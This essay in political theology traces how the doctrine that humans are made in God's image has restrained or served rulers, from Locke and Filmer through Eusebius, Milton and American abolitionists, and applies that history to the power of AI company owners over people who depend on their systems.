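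Waldron doubts that anyone can defend basic equality without some religious foundation. In their review *Waldron's Locke and Locke's Waldron*, Stolzenberg and Yaffe (2006) object that Locke's belief in natural equality seems to have guided his reading of the Bible, just as a belief in inequality guided Filmer's. They may well be right about both men's motives, and anyone who finds a political programme in Genesis should take the warning seriously. But Locke's reading still fits the text better, because the grant is in the plural and the list of creatures does not include people. The text supports his first two steps, but for the third he also needed arguments about fathers, heirs and reason that do not come from Genesis 1.

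One of Locke's reasons is that God made human beings intellectual creatures "and so capable of dominion". This is more troubling now than it was in 1689, because if intelligence qualifies a creature to rule, a more intelligent machine might seem better qualified. But a royal office does not pass to the most intelligent candidate. Pharaoh put Joseph in charge of Egypt because of his wisdom, yet kept the throne himself.

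### What grounds the Bible's kings had

Filmer complained that he could not find anywhere in the Bible where God lets a people govern itself or choose its rulers. He noted that the prophet Hosea treats having no king as a punishment, and that in Genesis 17:6 God promises Abraham, as a blessing, that kings will come from him. These texts are good evidence against the view that the Bible forbids kings, but they do not support the claim that kings rule by birthright. If royal power had passed down from Adam, Abraham's family would either have had it already or have had no claim to it. God promises them something new, which is the kind of further ground the argument requires.

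God also often passes over the eldest son, who should rule by Filmer's standards. Jacob was the younger twin, David was the youngest of eight brothers, and Solomon became king while an older brother was alive and wanted the throne.

The law of the king in Deuteronomy 17:14-20 fits the four steps well. It allows the Israelites to have a king if they want one, provided God chooses him and he is one of their own people. It limits his horses, wives and gold, and requires him to write out a copy of the law for himself and read it all his life, partly so that his heart may not "be lifted up above his brothers". So the king gives orders to people who are still his brothers. The law has no provision for what they may do if he forgets this.

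In 1 Samuel 8, God tells Samuel that by asking for a king the people have rejected God as their king. Samuel then tells them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters as perfumers, cooks and bakers, the best of their fields, vineyards and olive groves, and a tenth of their grain and flocks. In the end, he says, "you shall be his slaves". The people still want a king to judge them and fight their battles. Aquinas would have recognized both as concerns for the common good.

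Defenders of monarchy have pointed out that the Hebrew word for the king's "ways" in this passage can also mean his rights. In that case, Samuel is telling the people what they will owe their king. But he also tells them that they will cry out because of the king and that God will not answer, which would be odd if he thought the king's demands were fair.

None of these texts suggests that a king rules because he is a higher kind of being. His rule rests on God's choice, the people's request and, in David's case, an agreement with the elders of Israel (2 Samuel 5:3). This supports the fourth step, but it also shows how easy it can become for a ruler to meet the burden of justifying his rule. If he only has to say that God chose him, nobody can check his claim. Deuteronomy at least adds a written law, which the king's subjects could also know.

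### Equal partners in one task

Some Christians think that shared royal rank does more than put a burden on rulers. One of them, writing for CBE International, an organization that argues for the equality of men and women in the church and in marriage, describes in *The Image of God as a Statement of Mutuality* how he and his wife ran a student Bible camp. Their supervisor had made them co-directors, so neither needed to ask which had authority over the other. He argues that God likewise settled how human beings stand towards each other by making them all co-rulers of one earth.

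The obvious objection is that the two were equals only at the camp. He replies that governing the earth is the whole human task, so nothing people do falls outside the camp. This is a stretch, because punishing a thief and comforting a widow are both human tasks, and it is hard to see either as a way of ruling fish, birds and livestock.

He is more persuasive when he explains why equals can still have bosses. He and his wife took turns leading planning meetings, and whoever led had authority for that evening. He calls this secondary authority and thinks it is fine as long as the deeper equality remains real. If he had made every decision himself, his wife would have been a director in name only. He treats children as kings in training and says parents' authority over them fades as the children learn.

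This distinction helps specify the burden in the fourth step. A ruler needs a good reason for having authority and must also use it in a way that leaves the other people's rank real. CBE International's writer claims that ruling the earth is everything human beings do, but the argument needs only C. S. Lewis's point that people rule one another partly through their control of nature. Much of what Samuel's king takes is fields, vineyards and flocks, and the list ends with the people becoming his slaves. If the people had kept a real share in governing the land, the water and the food, the king would have found it much harder to govern them.

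### Owning a machine that other people need

The owner of an AI company could use the distinction between things and people in his own defense. He could argue that chips and models are things, that God told human beings to rule things, and that his company bought or built its chips and models lawfully and claims no authority over anybody. He could add that critics who called the owner of a machine a ruler would be repeating the mistake of Filmer, who wrongly inferred from Adam's ownership of the earth that Adam ruled over people.

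Locke dealt with a very similar case at the end of his chapter on Genesis 1:28. He argued that even if God had given Adam the whole earth as private property, it would not follow that Adam was king, and that the most Filmer could say is that Adam might starve anyone who refused to obey him.

Locke answers that God told people to multiply, so he would hardly have made them all "depend upon the will of a man for their subsistence". God also gave everyone in desperate need a right to what others have left over, so an owner who uses that need to make someone his vassal is no better than a robber who holds "a dagger at his throat" and offers him death or slavery. If a starving man does agree to serve, the owner's authority comes from the agreement and not from owning the land. Otherwise, Locke says, a person could become a sovereign by having a full barn during a shortage, or by being in a boat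 or knowing how to swim when someone else was drowning.

The swimmer is the most useful of these examples for AI because he owns nothing. He has power over the drowning man only because the man will die without his help. By the same reasoning, the owner of an AI system rules only a thing while its users can leave, but also rules people once they depend on it, like the farmer who cannot water the fields without it.

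Locke was thinking mainly of people in extreme want. Losing access to a chatbot is not comparable to starving, but being unable to get paid, buy food or see a doctor without one company's system would come much closer. Locke also extended the point to people who give up their freedom to save "anything dear" to them, which could include a family business.

The right to relief has the same weakness as the universal destination of goods, since a generous owner could satisfy it and keep all the control. Locke's first answer, that God would not have put everyone's survival in one man's hands, goes further because it is an objection to the owner's position, even if he has never turned anyone away. This is close to Pettit's objection to a master's power, which applies whether or not the master uses it.

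AI also differs from land and grain because it can tell people what to do. An AI system can assign shifts, turn down a loan or choose whom to interview, and whoever sets its instructions directs those people through it. A company may buy the system as equipment and then use it as a foreman. The fourth step then applies even if the workers could easily find other jobs, because somebody is already giving them orders. Their employer can usually justify those orders by a contract, but the firm that supplied the model may also have shaped them, and it has no agreement with the workers.

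If people use the system themselves, the company will probably say they accepted its terms. Locke would give this some weight, but he held that a man who submits to another gives him no more power "than he has consented to". Someone who clicks a button to get help with a tax return has agreed to very little. If she could not earn a living without the system, Locke's comparison with the dagger makes even that agreement doubtful. Filmer's objection to consent would still apply to her children, who may grow up depending on the same company without agreeing to anything.

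## Whether the idea has restrained rulers or served them

Christians have taught for nearly two thousand years that human beings are made in the image of God. For most of that time Christians lived under kings, and many Christians owned slaves. Their history provides plenty of evidence on whether the belief restrains powerful people, and much of it is discouraging.

### Emperors who copied heaven

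In the summer of 336, Eusebius, a bishop from Palestine, gave a speech before Constantine, the first Christian emperor of Rome, at the celebration of his thirty years on the throne. In the speech, *Oration in Praise of the Emperor Constantine*, Eusebius argued that heaven has one ruler and that Constantine modelled his government on it. He called equal power for everyone "anarchy and disorder".

Soon afterwards Eusebius told the same audience that God had made man in his image and as "a royal creature", because man alone on earth has the capacity "to rule and to obey". This comes close to the royal reading, and he evidently expected the emperor to like it. If obeying is part of what makes people royal, subjects can fulfil their royal nature by obeying their ruler.

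Much of this picture was not originally Christian. *Eusebius of Caesarea In Praise of Constantine* reports the historian Norman Baynes's proposal that it came from Greek theories of kingship, in which God chooses the ruler and the ruler imitates God. Eusebius, a bishop, was reviving a claim much like the one that Genesis had supposedly taken from kings.

Eusebius did set a limit, saying that a man enslaved to rage or greed has no true right to be called emperor. But nobody in the hall could apply this test. Ten years earlier Constantine had executed his eldest son, Crispus, and when Eusebius listed the sons who had shared their father's power, he left Crispus out.

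Later in the century an anonymous writer in Rome, whom scholars call Ambrosiaster, applied the image to kings directly. He wrote that the king has God's image as the bishop has Christ's, and that kings bear it so that everyone else will be subject to one person. Because David had honoured King Saul even after God rejected Saul, Ambrosiaster thought that a bad or pagan king deserved honour for his office. He also denied that women were made in God's image. In the twelfth century a standard collection of church law repeated this argument under Augustine's name, despite the words "male and female" in Genesis.

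Defenders of absolute monarchy still made similar claims in the seventeenth century. James I told the English Parliament in 1610 that kings sit on God's throne and that God himself calls them gods. Bishop Bossuet, who taught Louis XIV's son, invited his readers to look at a whole people united in one man and see the image of God in kings. Neither had to deny that a peasant was also made in God's image, because they used the word "image" in two senses, one for everybody and one for the king.

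Yet a deputy has a superior, and opponents of kings used that point against them. *A Defense of Liberty Against Tyrants*, which a French Protestant published anonymously in 1579, starts from the same belief that kings get their power from God. It concludes that a king's jurisdiction, unlike God's, has limits. The writer, working a few years after Catholics had massacred thousands of French Protestants, wanted lesser magistrates to resist a king who broke God's law.

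### What a bishop could do

In his *Selected Letters*, Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, told an emperor, "Although you are Emperor, you ought to be all the more subject to God." In 390 the emperor Theodosius had thousands of people killed in Thessalonica after a riot. Ambrose refused to celebrate communion in his presence, and Theodosius did public penance.

Ambrose's rebuke of Theodosius is probably the most famous case of a Christian restraining a Roman emperor, and it did not depend on the image of God. Ambrose reminded Theodosius that King David had repented. More importantly, he could deny the emperor communion, which Theodosius wanted. Middleton thinks that if everyone is God's image, nobody needs a priest to reach God, but an emperor who believed that could have ignored Ambrose.

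Ambrose's independence did not always protect the weak. Two years earlier a Christian mob had burned down a synagogue at Callinicum, on the Euphrates, and Theodosius had ordered the local bishop to pay for a new one. Ambrose refused to go on with a service until the emperor dropped the order, which left the Jews of Callinicum worse off than if the church had deferred to the emperor.

In the ninth century Jonas, bishop of Orléans, made this independence a principle. According to First Things' *Justice of the king*, he ranked bishops above kings because bishops answer for the king's soul, and he wrote that a king must oppress no one unjustly and must defend strangers, orphans and widows. In 833 a group of Frankish bishops imposed penance on the emperor Louis the Pious on behalf of his sons, who had just overthrown him.

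### Born to command

In the seventeenth century some English writers used the image of God to argue against kingship itself. Jordon, in *'Born to command and not to obey'*, quotes the poet John Milton's claim in *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* (1649) that all men are born free because they are the image of God, and were "born to command and not to obey". Constantine's bishop, by contrast, had said that God made man both to rule and to obey. Milton concluded that a king holds his power in trust from the people, who may take it back.

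But his tract restrained nobody. Liberty Fund's *Milton on the Right to Depose a Tyrant King* notes that it appeared a fortnight after Charles I's death. Soldiers had already barred from Parliament the members who still wanted to negotiate with the king, and the remaining members had set up the court that sentenced him to death. Milton's title page defended the right of "any who have the Power" to call a tyrant to account. In practice that meant the army. The new government soon gave Milton a job. Neufeld (2002), in *For any who have the Power*, connects the tract with "oligarchic republicanism", which is rule by a few without a king.

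Milton's later career supports that description. By 1660 most English people seemed to want a king again. In *The Readie and Easie Way to Establish a Free Commonwealth*, Milton begged them to keep the republic and proposed a ruling council whose members would sit for life. He thought a minority could justly force a majority to stay free. He still believed that people were born to command, but he thought most of them wanted the wrong thing, and he was prepared to let a few command on their behalf. The monarchy was restored within months. That same year John Moore published *A Glimpse of the Excellency of a Kingly Government*, whose first chapter is headed "That it is most Godly".

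The Levellers, a movement of pamphleteers, soldiers and London tradespeople, wanted a much wider share in government. Their best-known leader, John Lilburne, argued from Genesis in 1646 that all men and women descended from Adam and Eve are "equal and alike in power, dignity, authority, and majesty". Lilburne applied "majesty", a word used for kings, to everyone two centuries before anyone could read an Assyrian letter. He accepted authority over other people only by agreement. The demands in the Levellers' *Agreement of the People* included regular elections, equality before the law, religious freedom and an end to conscription, according to Mises Daily. But their proposals gave women no vote, and a later version also excluded servants and people living on charity.

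Lilburne had good reason to distrust the army that had beaten the king. He wanted to keep one tyrant, the king, to balance another, the army, until people knew what freedoms the army would grant. Oliver Cromwell crushed a mutiny by Leveller soldiers in May 1649 and had three of them shot. That October the government tried Lilburne for treason. He told the jurors to know their own power, and they acquitted him. Another jury acquitted him in 1653, but this time Cromwell's government kept him in prison anyway.

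Gerrard Winstanley, whose followers, the Diggers, planted vegetables on common land in Surrey, saw that removing a king might not end the wrongs of monarchy. In *New yeers gift* he wrote that "Kingly power" can be held by one man, who calls it prerogative, or by many, who call it the privilege of Parliament. Either way, he argued, it denies people the equal freedom in the earth that God gave them at creation. This is nearly the objection from Genesis, and it would apply equally to a board of directors. Local landowners had the Diggers' crops and houses destroyed within about a year.

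### Slaveholders who agreed

American opponents of slavery used Genesis 1 much as Gregory of Nyssa had. Maria Stewart, a free Black woman in Boston, told her Black readers in 1831 that God had made them in his own glorious image, given them dominion over the animals and crowned them with glory and honour. She combined Genesis 1 with Psalm 8, as modern defenders of the royal reading do. The law treated her readers as inferior, and she wanted them to educate themselves and claim their rights.

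Angelina Grimké, the daughter of a slaveholding judge in South Carolina, tried to persuade fellow Southerners to oppose slavery. In her *Appeal to the Christian Women of the South* (1836), she called Genesis 1 a charter of human rights. She argued that it gives human beings rule over animals but never over one another, and that someone made in God's image "never can properly be termed a thing". The postmaster in Charleston burned the copies that arrived, and the police told her mother that Grimké would be arrested if she came home.

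Some slaveholders accepted that Black people were made in the image of God and still defended slavery. James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian minister who owned slaves, preached in Charleston in 1850 at the opening of a church for Black worshippers. He attacked the scientists who claimed that Black people were a separate species. He said that white Christians saw in Black people the same humanity "in which we glory as the image of God", and were not ashamed to call them brothers. He then defended slavery by arguing that a master has a right to the slave's labour but not to the man himself.

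Thornwell shows that the doctrine may do little to restrain a powerful person who sincerely accepts it. He needed only to describe his power as power over something other than the person. The owner of an AI company who says he controls machines, not people, makes a similar argument, though a much truer one, since he owns nobody's body.

Grimké's argument brought people into the movement against slavery, but it took a war to free the slaves of South Carolina. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army.

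### King and the clergy of Birmingham

Martin Luther King Jr. preached on the image of God in Atlanta on 4 July 1965. He said that "there are no gradations in the image of God" and that every person, "from a treble white to a bass black", matters on God's keyboard. King explained the image as a capacity for fellowship with God, which is the relational reading, so the best-known modern use of the idea against an unjust government did not involve ancient kings.

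Some of King's opponents also affirmed the doctrine. In January 1963, after Alabama's new governor promised "segregation forever", white clergymen in the state published an appeal for calm, which affirmed that every human being is created in the image of God and is entitled to respect. In April, eight of them called King's demonstrations in Birmingham unwise and untimely. King, who was in the city's jail, replied that oppressors never give up power voluntarily and that the oppressed have to demand it.

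His first campaign had already shown how they could do so. Most bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, were Black. In December 1955 they stopped riding, and for more than a year they walked or used carpools, many of which churches organized. The city could not make them ride, and the bus company lost most of its income. City officials still refused to give in, and segregation on the buses ended only when the federal courts, whose judges the city could not dismiss, struck it down.

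### Whether royal language is itself the problem

Some theologians would say that the doctrine has such a poor record partly because of its royal language. Middleton took up their objections in 1994. Sallie McFague argued in *Models of God* (1987) that Christians had based their picture of God as an absolute monarch on men's rule over women, and that this picture then made such rule seem right. She thought a kindly monarch was a problem too, because people who expect a ruler to look after the world may stop taking responsibility for it. She suggested thinking of God as a mother, a lover or a friend instead.

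Catherine Keller criticizes Genesis 1 itself in *From a Broken Web* (1986). As Middleton reports it, she sees the chapter as a more gentlemanly version of *Enuma Elish* that hides the young god's killing of Tiamat without giving it up. She also thinks that ruling turns the ruled into an object and, eventually, a demon. Middleton answers that she is too suspicious, because creation in Genesis is peaceful and good from the start and most scholars no longer accept her view that the Hebrew word for "the deep" comes from Tiamat's name. Middleton has the stronger argument about the ancient text. But Keller's point about ruling does not depend on the Hebrew, and a company that sees its users only as sources of data might illustrate it quite well.

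Walter Brueggemann, the Old Testament scholar who blamed Joseph for Pharaoh's monopoly, warns that grounding any existing social order in creation, not only kingship, makes it seem impossible to change. The main white Dutch Reformed church in South Africa did this in 1974, when its report on race affirmed that all people are one in origin but then used the command to fill the earth and the story of Babel to defend racial separation. Middleton reads the Babel story as an attack on empire.

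Middleton accepts the danger but thinks Brueggemann's account is incomplete. Middleton grew up in a small church that taught a great deal about sin and salvation but almost nothing about creation, and its members did not try to change society. He became interested in changing the world when he learned to think of creation as how things were meant to be, because this gave him a standard for judging the present. The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner had made a similar point in the 1930s. When Karl Barth attacked Brunner's appeal to the order of creation, partly because the Nazis were appealing to such an order, Brunner replied that the idea could also be revolutionary.

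Middleton worries most about Gary North, who used the royal reading itself. North belonged to Christian Reconstruction, an American movement that wanted to govern by Old Testament law, including its punishments. In 1982 he published a commentary on Genesis called *The Dominion Covenant*, a title Middleton calls ominous. North distrusted big government, so he was not simply a lover of power. But in an essay from the same year he looked forward to a Christian order that would finally deny religious liberty to the enemies of God. That hope conflicts with the royal reading if God's enemies are also his royal images.

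Like Ambrosiaster and Milton, North added a qualification that in practice denied some people what Genesis gives to everyone. Ambrosiaster's qualification was being a man, Milton's was wanting freedom, and North's was accepting God's law. People who run AI companies might one day make understanding the technology another qualification.

Middleton replies to all these critics that people can also use ideas other than creation and kingship to oppress others. Any position can become an excuse for domination if its holders exempt it from criticism, and he says he has met feminists as triumphant as any follower of North. Human beings have power whatever they call it, so the question is "how they organize and use such power". He adds that the New Testament changes what ruling means. Jesus, whom it calls the image of God, tells his disciples not to lord it over people as other rulers do, and says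 he came to serve (Mark 10:42-45).

He is right about the alternatives. Slaveholders often called their slaves part of the family, and a picture of God as a parent would not have troubled them. But though people can abuse any metaphor, that doesn't mean all metaphors are equally easy to abuse, and a language of command obviously appeals to people who already give commands. Talk of service does little to prevent abuse either. Some popes have led armies, even though popes have called themselves the servant of the servants of God since the sixth century.

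### Who did the restraining

None of these rulers or slaveholders gave up power because he had reflected on Genesis 1. Those who restrained them were usually people below them or outside their control who could refuse something they needed. Ambrose could withhold communion, jurors a conviction, and the people of Montgomery their bus fares. The idea of the image of God probably helped most by persuading such people that they were entitled to refuse and that refusing was worth hardships such as walking to work for a year.

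It is hard to say how much the idea contributed. People who did not believe in Genesis have also overthrown kings, and we can't know how the Montgomery boycott would have gone with a different theology. The history also gives little direct evidence about the effect of the contrast with Babylonian kings, because scholars worked it out so recently that Stewart and Lilburne made their arguments without it.

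Converting the people who control AI to the idea is therefore not a reliable way to restrain them. Some may come to believe it sincerely, as Thornwell did, and still not change their conduct. Ambrose had a hold over Theodosius because he could refuse him communion, but a bishop can't expect the same hold over a chief executive who doesn't badly want communion.

The better hope is that people who accept the idea will use what the companies still need from them as leverage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Their influence depended on being hard to replace, and they did not need Genesis to use it. Customers, voters and local councils that approve data centres have some of the same power. Courts can help too, if somebody will enforce their judgments against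 a company or a president.

AI could weaken nearly all of these. A company whose models do its engineering has less to fear from its engineers, and a president with machines that follow his orders need not worry that soldiers will refuse them on grounds of conscience. The Montgomery boycott put pressure on the bus company because it could not run without passengers. Churches and other movements that want a share in controlling AI will have the most influence while its owners still depend on other people, so they would be unwise to wait until everyone agrees about what Genesis means.
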